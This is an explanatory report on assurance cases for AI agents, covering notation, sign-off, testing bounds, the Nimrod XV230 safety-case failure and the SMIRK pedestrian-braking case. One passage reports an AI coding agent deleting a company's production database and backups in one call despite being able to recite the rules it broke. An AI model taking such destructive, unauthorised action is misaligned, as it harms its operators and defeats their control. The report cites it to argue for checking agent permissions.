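# Assurance cases for AI agents: how they are built, who signs them and what regulators expect them to show

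## What an assurance case is, and why learned behaviour makes it harder to argue

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The property can be safety, security, reliability, fairness or anything else people need to rely on. Engineers call an assurance case for safety a safety case. Its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British industries where a single accident can kill many people have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, governments, researchers and AI companies have adopted the idea for AI systems, including AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one.

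Published definitions list the same parts of a case but set different standards for the argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company, asks for an argument that is "reasoned and compelling", and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) ties the claim to "a defined application in a defined environment". The international definition, as quoted in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), is stricter. It requires the argument to be "convincing and sound", where sound means that the conclusion follows from the premises and that every premise is true. No reviewer can fully check that every premise is true for a real system, so this condition is probably best read as a target.

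The top claim has to concern an outcome, however it is worded. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) emphasises this. The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. A developer who reports having run the best available tests has described a process, and must still explain why the results mean that the system is safe enough.

### A small case in words

Take an invented agent that deletes expired files from a company's archive. A very short case for it might run as follows.

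- Top claim: the agent deletes expired files without unacceptable loss of records.
- Context: one company's archive, one named version of the model, one fixed set of permissions. "Unacceptable" means more than one wrong deletion in a thousand, or any permanent loss of a file that the company must keep.
- Sub-claim A: at most one deletion in a thousand is wrong.
- Evidence for A: 3,000 test deletions without an error.
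- Sub-claim B: staff can restore any deleted file for thirty days.
- Evidence for B: the permission settings, which keep the agent away from the backups, and the record of a restore drill.
- Assumption: whoever needs a missing file notices within thirty days.
- Defeater: all the test files came from the accounts department, so the result may not hold for engineering drawings.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these pieces, which here is that mistakes are rare and staff can undo the ones that happen. The one-in-a-thousand figure is the acceptance criterion, the level of performance that the case must show. The archive, the model version and the permissions are the operating conditions, and the case applies only under these conditions. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. The author has to address it, and here could test files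 from every department, narrow the case to the accounts department, or record the doubt and ask someone to accept it. If the archive held aircraft maintenance records, a lost file could get someone killed, and the same structure would serve as a safety case.

### Two ways of writing it down

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for such arguments. It came out of a University of York project in the early 1990s and owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. Claims, which GSN calls "goals", go in rectangles, strategies for dividing a claim go in parallelograms, references to evidence go in circles, and assumptions go in ovals marked with the letter A. Lines with solid arrowheads show support and lines with hollow ones show context. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can support itself. A hollow diamond marks a claim left undeveloped, so reviewers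 can quickly find the unfinished parts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument.

Adelard, the London safety consultancy where Stroud works, developed the Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) form. It has fewer symbols and puts more weight on the type of each reasoning step. Stroud lists five permitted steps: splitting a claim into parts, making a vague term precise, replacing an object with an equivalent one, calculating or proving a value, and tying a claim to evidence. In the archive case, giving "unacceptable" a number makes a vague term precise. Moving from a test copy of the archive to the live one is a replacement, which needs its own defence because the two may not be equivalent. A later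 version of the method, Assurance 2.0, by John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, makes defeaters a formal part of the case, each with its own sub-case where necessary. It aims for confidence that no credible doubt or new evidence could overturn, which is hard to achieve for a system that learned its behaviour.

Authors tend to skip the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published argument for a frontier AI system in which test results sit directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without that reasoning, a reviewer cannot tell why those results should bear on the claim.

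### Where the practice comes from

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to British nuclear regulation in 1965, but Stroud traces the concept to Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform where 167 people died in 1988. The two accounts are compatible if safety cases began in nuclear licensing and the Cullen report led to a law requiring them offshore. Offshore operators must now submit a safety case showing that they have identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risk to people as far as is reasonably practicable. *Argument-based assurance cases*, AI guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists later rules and standards in other industries, including railway safety regulations from 2006 and a defence standard from 2007. The practice spread to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in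 2017.

This history stems from a change in how Britain regulates. Until the mid-1970s, according to Stroud, Britain regulated workplace safety through many specific rules, which lawmakers had added one at a time in response to events since the Industrial Revolution and which lagged behind the technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set a goal and left open how to meet it.

Some regulators prescribe a list of tests and let anyone who passes them operate. Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars is an example, and one of Stroud's slides shows a pass certificate for a car with a nail in one tyre and a cracked rear lamp. Other regulators set goals and expect the duty holder, the organisation or person legally responsible for the risk, to show how the system achieves them. One such goal is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the duty holder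 must keep reducing it until the cost of a further step would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Goal-setting suits new technology because nobody has to write the right list of tests in advance, but it also gives the duty holder a lot of freedom. NCC Group, Adelard's parent company, warns that an unqualified goal such as "safe enough" invites companies to cherry-pick data and claim they have met it. Safety engineers call the bureaucratic version of this problem "paper safety", meaning a case that exists to confirm a decision already taken. It is hard to say how often goal-setting works better than prescription. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think safety cases are effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

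### Who signs, and for what

Someone on the developer's staff usually writes the case, and an assessor from outside that team reports on whether it holds. The duty holder then decides whether to go ahead, and in regulated industries the regulator may have to agree. These roles can merge, and Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator sometimes acts as both reviewer and decision-maker. In the nuclear industry, a framework from the operator EDF Energy, reproduced by Stroud, protects the assessor's independence by splitting the justification for a complex component in two. Half rests on the manufacturer's good practice and half on checks made independently of the manufacturer, and no technique may count towards both.

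Each of these people may sign, and their signatures mean different things. Someone who signs for completeness vouches that the claim, the argument, the evidence and the assumptions are all present. An earlier edition of the international standard on assurance-case structure, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, required these parts to be present but expressly placed no requirement on their quality. The archive case would meet that standard even though its test files were all accounts files.

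An assessor who signs that the argument holds vouches for much more, namely that the evidence supports the claims and that every open defeater has an answer. A competent assessor would stop at the accounts-only files.

The actual sign-off is the duty holder's decision to accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after all safeguards. Some risk always remains, and as Feakins and colleagues describe the practice, its owner must either accept it or spend more on reducing it. The strength of the argument does not settle this decision, because a duty holder can reasonably accept a weak argument about a small, well-understood risk and refuse a strong argument about a risk the organisation should not take. Sign-off can go wrong when the duty holder mistakes a signature for completeness for the assessor's verdict, or when that verdict is itself mistaken. The British military aircraft Nimrod,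 for example, flew with an approved safety case that was wrong.

### What changes when behaviour is learned

For ordinary software, much of the evidence comes from tracing requirements. Suppose that the archive tool must never delete a file under legal hold. An engineer can trace that requirement to a part of the design, then to a few lines of code that check a flag, and then to a test that runs those lines. The engineer can also trace backwards from the code, and any code that doesn't serve a requirement is suspect. An assessor can check each step for gaps.

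A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, breaks the chain early. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody can identify a group of those numbers that implements the legal-hold rule. A test can still show that the network kept a particular file. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the British nuclear regulator, describes current AI applications as opaque in their decision-making and generally lacking a specification of expected behaviour, and concludes that this makes hazard analysis very difficult.

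The lack of a specification is probably the more fundamental problem. Developers tend to use learning where they cannot write the rules down. Nobody has a full list of rules for recognising that a contract is still in force, so the developer uses examples instead. Without that list, a tester cannot establish that a set of tests is complete. *The Safety of Autonomy* makes the same point about autonomous systems, whose objectives are often only partly defined or left implicit.

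Updates also make the case harder to argue. When a programmer changes one function in ordinary software, engineers can work out which other parts call it and retest those. A network uses largely the same numbers for every input, so a little extra training to improve its handling of invoices may also alter what it does with drawings. Test results for the old version are therefore weaker evidence about the new one, and a new model version has to count as a change trigger, an event that requires someone to review the case before use continues. The problem is worse for systems that keep learning in operation. Adelard reason that a case for such a system would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which they judge usually infeasible. They mostly confine their analysis to systems whose training stops before deployment.

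The older methods are still useful. A study for ONR, the British nuclear regulator, found ONR's safety assessment principles strong even for AI, though the guidance beneath them needs fresh interpretation. Adelard recommend analysing the whole system before the AI component inside it. This helps in the archive case because sub-claim B depends on permissions and backups, which are ordinary engineering that an assessor can trace. Relying more on sub-claim B makes the argument depend less on the network. There are also methods for the learned component itself, and the published safety case for SMIRK, a learned braking system, uses some of them. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, propose using causal models of the system and its surroundings to check whether the safety requirements are complete. They still expect some uncertainty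 to remain, because the environment is too complex to capture fully.

### What an agent adds

An agent is usually a language model inside a layer of ordinary software, called scaffolding, which gives it memory, a workflow and tools such as a database connection. It works in long sequences of steps, so small error rates add up. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of completing a 200-step task without an error is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Real agents sometimes correct their own mistakes and sometimes build on them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

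Tools turn a wrong output into a wrong action. Stroud quotes the founder of the software company PocketOS, who wrote in April 2026 that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call. This is only the founder's account, but it describes exactly the event that sub-claim B rules out, and it shows how important it is to check what the agent's credentials permit. When asked to explain, the agent accurately listed the safety rules it had broken, so a model's ability to recite a rule is poor evidence that the model will follow it.

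An agent also works in an open environment. It reads files, messages and web pages that its developer has never seen, and some of the people who wrote them may want to mislead it. The system itself also keeps changing. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind traditional assurance cases: the system is fairly stable, the evidence is fairly stable, and people manage the changes. But an agent's owner may edit its prompt or swap a tool in an afternoon without touching the model, AI tools may select or summarise the evidence, and changes can come faster than anyone can revise the case by hand.

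### How much a clean test run can support

With no trace to follow, the author of a case for a learned system leans more heavily on testing, and it helps to know how far testing reaches. Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

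- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
- for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after such a run. In the archive case n is 3,000 and the bound is 0.001, which only just meets the acceptance criterion of one in a thousand. A single error in the 3,000 trials would have raised the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in a thousand, and the result would no longer have supported sub-claim A.

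The bound holds only if the trials are independent and representative. If the 3,000 files were near-copies of thirty templates, the run might provide little more evidence than thirty trials, and the bound would be closer to 10%. To make the trials representative, the tester must draw them from the operating conditions, in the proportions the agent will meet, and run them on the version that will go into use. The accounts-only defeater undermines representativeness, as do a model update the week after the test and an attacker, who looks for inputs on which the agent fails instead of picking them at random.

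Even when both conditions hold, counting failures cannot realistically show that the worst risks are acceptably low. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that an AI system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the same formula, a developer would need about thirty million independent years of operation without such an event to show that the risk is below that threshold. The assurance case therefore has to rest mostly on other evidence, such as evidence that the system lacks the ability to do the harm or that safeguards would stop it.

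## The Nimrod aircraft: an approved safety case that was wrong

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire on a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 service personnel on board. The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner, and XV230 had entered service in 1969. The fleet had an approved safety case, finished the year before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review of the wider causes and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a safety case written with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

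### How the fire started

Investigators had little physical evidence because enemy forces cut short their time at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. A board of inquiry, and then Haddon-Cave, reconstructed the likely sequence from photographs and the surviving recording equipment. Fuel entered the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment in the lower fuselage, and ignited on a hot-air duct. The fuel most probably overflowed from a valve during air-to-air refuelling. The next most likely source was a leaking coupling between fuel pipes. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, said in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the cause "will never finally be determined".

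The hazard had built up over twenty years. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, its successor added an air-conditioning unit fed by the duct in about 1979, and a permanent refuelling system followed in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the regulator set up after the accident, says it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. If the fuel came from the valve, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, on an aircraft that had been correctly maintained and flown. Testing either part against its own specification would have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from their positions relative to each other.

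### What the safety case got wrong

Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Nimrod safety case listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73, and the Ministry of Defence team classed it as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

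The Military Aviation Authority compares the Nimrod's safety case with the aircraft itself. Four of the errors in the safety case concern the bay where the fire started or the fuel that could reach it.

| What the safety case claimed | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| The duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply the air conditioning |
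| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some insulation was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Simple arithmetic would have shown that the estimated leak rate was implausible. If the rate applied to the whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would imply 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. The estimate would be less absurd if it applied to each coupling separately, but the regulator still judges it far too optimistic.

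"Tolerable" might have been a fair conclusion if all four claims had been true, so a reviewer who checked only the logic could have passed the case. The claims were false, and finding that out meant looking at the aircraft or asking someone who worked on it. But the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in writing the case, and few knew it existed. The complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

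The safety case also missed a hazard that earlier flights had revealed. Fuel expelled from the overflow valve during refuelling could run back along the outside of the fuselage and re-enter through joints further aft. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### Who signed, and what they had read

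BAE carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes their roles.

1. BAE wrote the hazard analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation of further work. H73 was among them.
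2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the task was complete and ready for signature. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.
3. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, and its staff asked no intelligent questions there. QinetiQ later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports.
4. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, with too little supervision. It didn't read the reports carefully either, and it signed.
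5. The team then classified the outstanding hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable".

The two percentages overlap because H73 was both open and unclassified, so between 40% and just under 70% of the hazards had something unresolved. Anyone who read the reports and counted the open entries would have seen that the work was unfinished, even without knowing anything about aircraft, so the case would have failed a basic check for completeness.

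Each signature probably made the others look more reliable than they were. The project team could believe that an independent adviser had examined the work, and QinetiQ's staff could believe that the manufacturer had finished it, but neither belief had a solid basis. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. *The Nimrod Review* criticised eight people across the three organisations for their part in the safety case, and two senior officials who had presided over cuts and reorganisation. It describes a defence logistics organisation under heavy pressure to cut its output costs by 20% in five years.

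Everyone involved worked from the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the early flights were a poor guide to conditions in 2005, because the refuelling system had been permanently fitted for only about half of that time, the aircraft were ageing, and the fleet had become much busier since the late 1990s. The Military Aviation Authority also lists three earlier Nimrod losses, including one in which the crew had to ditch with a fire they could not suppress.

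### The reforms, and the "risk case" that the ministry turned down

Haddon-Cave found a culture of "paper safety" in military safety cases generally. He complained of safety cases padded to justify an invoice and of consultants who had never visited the aircraft they wrote about. He still wanted to keep the method, and in his 2017 speech he called safety cases "invaluable". His remedy was to write them in-house, keep them short and plain, and give front-line maintainers and operators a major role.

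In December 2009, the UK government announced a new military aviation authority and changes to the management of airworthiness and the ministry's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority now regulates every aircraft on the military register. Its rules make named people, called Aviation Duty Holders, accountable for the risk to life from flying, and require them to use a safety case to show how they manage that risk. Certification also changed. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon Cave* (2014) traces the accident to inadequately designed and certified modifications, and describes certification as a check that a competent organisation has built the system to a recognised standard.

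Naming a duty holder is an improvement only if that person understands the safety case. ONR, the nuclear regulator, states in its guidance to inspectors that the owner of a safety case must understand the case, how the facility operates, and the limits within which it may run. This requirement addresses what went wrong at the Nimrod handover more directly than another signature would.

Haddon-Cave's best-known proposal was to rename the safety case a "risk case", which he defined as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). He wanted to stop authors starting from the assumption that the system was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and its current direction on risk assessment, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), still uses the term "safety case". The aviation regulator still defines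 a safety case as a "compelling" argument that a system is safe, which is close to the wording Haddon-Cave wanted to replace.

Some AI researchers have since reused the name "risk case" for a document that they suggest reviewing alongside a developer's safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* has cited the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case and that industry authorities have already rejected it. They have a fair point about the history, but the ministry's rejection of a replacement doesn't show that a second document arguing the opposite side would be useless.

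Paper safety persisted after the reforms. Some years after the review, the Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were too often collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. Its audits also found that people did not properly understand what a robust case was or how to use one. The authority commissioned research, which was reported in October 2016, and rewrote its rules to say that a safety case should contain an argument tied to a defined context and maintained throughout the aircraft's life.

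### Leveson's objection and the replies

Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases tend to become self-fulfilling. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, generalised this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. A team that has to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may stop once it has enough. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

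The Nimrod errors fit this well. All four claims in the table made the aircraft look safer than it was, whereas random mistakes should sometimes make it look more dangerous. But this pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because people investigating a fire look for the mistakes that hid the danger and have little reason to list those that erred on the side of caution. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE had rushed the work, cut corners and deliberately withheld the number of open hazards. Confirmation bias explains why an honest engineer might accept a convenient leak rate, but it does not explain concealment, and changing how engineers frame the question would do little to prevent that.

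Safety-case researchers mostly accept the danger and argue that good practice can contain it. For example, Rushby and Bloomfield's Assurance 2.0 makes doubt part of the case through defeaters. For Nimrod, a defeater against the leak estimate might have read "maintenance records show far more leaks than this", and the author would have had to answer it with data. Defeaters expose known doubts, but they help less with doubts nobody has thought of, and an author who is sure the aircraft is safe may write only defeaters that are easy to answer.

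Somebody else therefore has to find the awkward ones. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned in 2008 that organisations recognise the skill of building a case but often overlook that of criticising one. The Military Aviation Authority repeats his warning and says that a healthy system needs someone to challenge the claims and assumptions. Appointing such a person is not enough, since QinetiQ held that role for Nimrod and the wrong case was still approved. The challenger has to read the case, have access to the system and its maintenance records, and be able to refuse to sign without being overruled to meet a schedule.

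Other replies concern timing. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. An early case can change the design, while one written after the design is settled tends to become what Kelly called an "apologetic safety case", which explains why each known weakness is acceptable. The Nimrod safety case came too late to change the original design, because the aircraft was about thirty years old when work on the case started. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised against reconstructing the case that the designers should have written. For an old system, they would start from how people use it now, look for hazards, and argue that "the risks are controlled".

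ONR accepts much of Leveson's point but keeps the safety case. It tells inspectors to watch for a "good news culture" and to assume that a facility is unsafe until someone proves otherwise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more critical. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That is a sound description of the ideal, but Greenblatt is worried about what a developer will do when it wants to release a product, and the Nimrod record supports his worry.

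### How much evidence there is that safety cases work

The little evidence on whether safety cases reduce harm comes mostly from the experience of regulators and inquiries, which shows how cases go wrong but rarely how often. ONR's guidance lists faults that its inspectors have met, such as claims that do not match the plant, unrealistically low failure frequencies, and expert judgement that nearly always supports the conclusion. It does not include how many cases had each fault or how many the inspectors missed.

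A senior railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Executives told the inquiry that they had been surprised by how valuable employees' contributions were. Haddon-Cave pointed out that the rail inquiry had already identified several of the faults he found in military aviation, including bureaucratic length and audits that checked process rather than substance. Finding the same faults in two industries suggests that they come from the method or its incentives, not just from one careless team. But these inquiries follow accidents, so they provide little evidence about safety cases that prevented one.

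Disasters are too rare for accident rates to show clearly whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every ten years and then adopts safety cases. Even if the safety cases had no effect, the chance of a decade without a disaster would be about 37%. Under the 3/n bound, it would take about thirty years without a disaster to show that the rate had fallen. By then the industry would also have new equipment, managers and laws, and nobody could say how much of the improvement was due to safety cases.

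A quicker experiment is to plant known errors in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find, preferably with a second group who receive the same evidence without the structured argument. This could show whether the format helps people spot bad reasoning, but we would learn much less about errors like Nimrod's. Reviewers who only read a claim about fire suppression can't discover that the equipment isn't there, so a realistic experiment would also have to give them access to the system.

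### The Ministry of Defence's rules for AI

The Ministry of Defence now has a separate directive for AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936 Part 1. It reached version 1.1 in November 2024, and the ministry describes it as its principal policy framework for AI. The cover note says that the armed forces should adopt AI "at pace" and that the ministry should assure its staff, Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely and responsibly. These two aims can conflict. The ministry reports on progress through officials called Responsible AI Senior Officers.

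Their responsibility for AI policy does not remove the duty holder's responsibility for safety. The Military Aviation Authority's rule covers every aircraft on the military register, so whoever is accountable for the risk to life from an aircraft that uses AI still needs a safety case for it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), budgets for this work have to allow for training, skills and technical assurance. The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which were among the first to apply the policy, briefed the panel on how they were doing it.

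In a notice to the organisations it regulates, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) says that assuring AI has much in common with assuring ordinary software, but differs in the detailed requirements and how engineers verify them. These differences may create risks that are hard to quantify in the safety case for the whole system. The regulator says that it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation". Architectural mitigation means designing the rest of the system so that a wrong output from the AI cannot cause harm by itself, for example by having conventional software reject any command outside fixed limits.

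This is sensible, but it makes the safety case depend heavily on the safeguards around the AI. The Nimrod safety case relied on a safeguard that did not exist, a fire suppression system. A safety case for the file-deleting agent would make an equivalent error if it claimed that the agent's permissions keep it away from the backups, based on a design document that no longer matched the settings. An assessor can check the claim by logging in with the agent's live credentials and trying to delete a dummy backup.

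## SMIRK: a published safety case for a learned braking system

SMIRK is a demonstration emergency-braking system that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. Anyone can download its safety case, which Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* along with the source code, test reports and 185 gigabytes of images. The team came from a Swedish research institute, a university and several engineering companies, and believed this was the first fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system.

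SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. The work is four years old and its network is tiny by current standards, but the safety case is still a good worked example because a reader can follow each step from hazard to test result and redo the arithmetic.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

A radar finds an object ahead and the software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a camera image goes to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network checks whether the boxed part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If confidence in the combined result is high enough, SMIRK brakes at full power. Otherwise it leaves the driver in control.

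The developers kept the operating conditions narrow so that they could complete the safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields on either side, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

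### AMLAS and its six stages

The argument follows AMLAS, a University of York method set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS is designed mainly for networks that finish training before deployment. It divides the work into six stages, each with a GSN template for its part of the argument. Developers can return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

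| Stage | What SMIRK's developers claimed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The recognition component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, within the operating conditions | Hazard workshop; descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| Requirements | The measurable requirements properly express those safety requirements | Formal inspection of the requirements document |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Data-generation scripts, code reviews, automated checks |
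| Model learning | The type of network and its settings suit the task | Development log; tests on 139,526 images |
| Verification | The network meets its requirements on images that played no part in development | Separate engineers' tests on 208,884 images |
| Deployment | The component works inside the complete braking system, which copes with predictable errors | 76 simulated drives; log of known errors; a detector for unfamiliar images |

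The scoping argument contains an explicit assumption that the requirements assigned to the component are the right ones. AMLAS leaves this assumption to be defended in the safety case for the whole system, so a product could be badly conceived even if its AMLAS case is perfect.

### From "brake for pedestrians" to measurable requirements

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The hazard workshop identified two ways SMIRK could violate this requirement. It could miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something else, which the developers call "ghost braking". Ghost braking can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

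The developers then wrote one requirement for each hazard. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to collision, and it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. Most of the numerical limits they set next apply within 80 metres, about the distance a car travels in four seconds at 70 km/h (78 metres). Within that range, the component must recognise 93% of pedestrians, locate them to within 50 centimetres, and make no more than one false detection per thousand images. Within 50 metres, it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians.

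A 7% miss rate is less lax than it sounds because it applies to single images, and the camera takes ten a second. Missing one delays detection by a tenth of a second, in which the vehicle travels about two metres at top speed. Several misses in a row are more dangerous, so another requirement limits how often the component may miss a pedestrian in more than one of five consecutive images.

The 93% target is weakly justified. Borg and colleagues took it from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then confirmed through a feasibility study and system tests that it worked for SMIRK. This shows that SMIRK can meet the target, but not that meeting it makes the system safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues expect acceptance criteria to come from comparison with an existing system, from standards, or from people who understand the setting. A stronger case would start from a tolerable collision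 rate and work out how many misses SMIRK could have without exceeding it.

The developers then turned these limits into twenty requirements on the data, grouped under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle, and each label box may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A table links the model requirements to the data requirements. An assessor checking how the developers addressed the need to recognise people of any size can use it to find the images that cover children and long distances.

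This table serves the same purpose as a trace from requirement to code in ordinary software, and it is the closest thing SMIRK has to a specification of what a pedestrian looks like. The link is weaker, though, because images of running children only give the network a chance to learn to recognise them, and tests have to show whether it did.

### Building the data set

Scripts generated all the data in the simulator. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scenarios, crossing the road or walking along it at different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928. Five simple shapes, such as a cone and a cube, crossed the road in another 100. The simulator labelled the images using the objects' positions, which avoided human error. The mix of men, women and children roughly matched that among pedestrians killed in Sweden, with extra women to reduce the risk of gender bias.

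The developers used each figure in only one part of the data. The network trained on a man in casual clothes, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes. The verification images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This makes the test harder and more informative, because the network cannot pass by memorizing the figures. It also means that the training data lacked the balance of the full data set, because it included no children or construction workers.

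### What the tests found

The recognition network was YOLOv5, a standard open-source model with about 7.5 million parameters. Engineers from one company led its development, and engineers from another, who took no part in that work, ran the verification. Both companies belonged to the same project, so the verifiers were independent of the model's developers but not of the project.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the detector for unfamiliar images |
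|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone made twice as many false detections as the limit allows. Braking would still have been right in some of these cases, because a detection counts as false if the predicted box overlaps too little with the true one, even when there is a real pedestrian inside it. But the network also mistook pyramids for people, and the developers needed the second network to prevent those errors.

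The last row of the table has two limits because Borg and colleagues allow repeated misses in up to 1% of sequences in their requirements, but up to 3% in their results section. The complete component, at 2.3%, meets only the 3% limit. An assessor would have to settle which limit applies before accepting the conclusion that SMIRK met every requirement.

### The detector for unfamiliar images

Engineers call an input that differs from the training data "out of distribution". A network may answer such an input confidently even though it has learned nothing relevant. SMIRK guards against this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. SMIRK's autoencoder compresses its input by about 97%, so it has to rely on patterns it learned from the training images. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between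 the original and rebuilt images is above 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the differences between a person and a cone. They then gave it only the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. Results were still unreliable at close range, so the detector ignores objects less than 10 metres away.

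On the verification images, SMIRK's filter rejected every simple shape and removed 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 metres. It also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres, which raised the miss rate there from 0.18% to 3.2%. On the developers' test images it had added only 20 misses at that range, so the problem was barely visible in the earlier testing.

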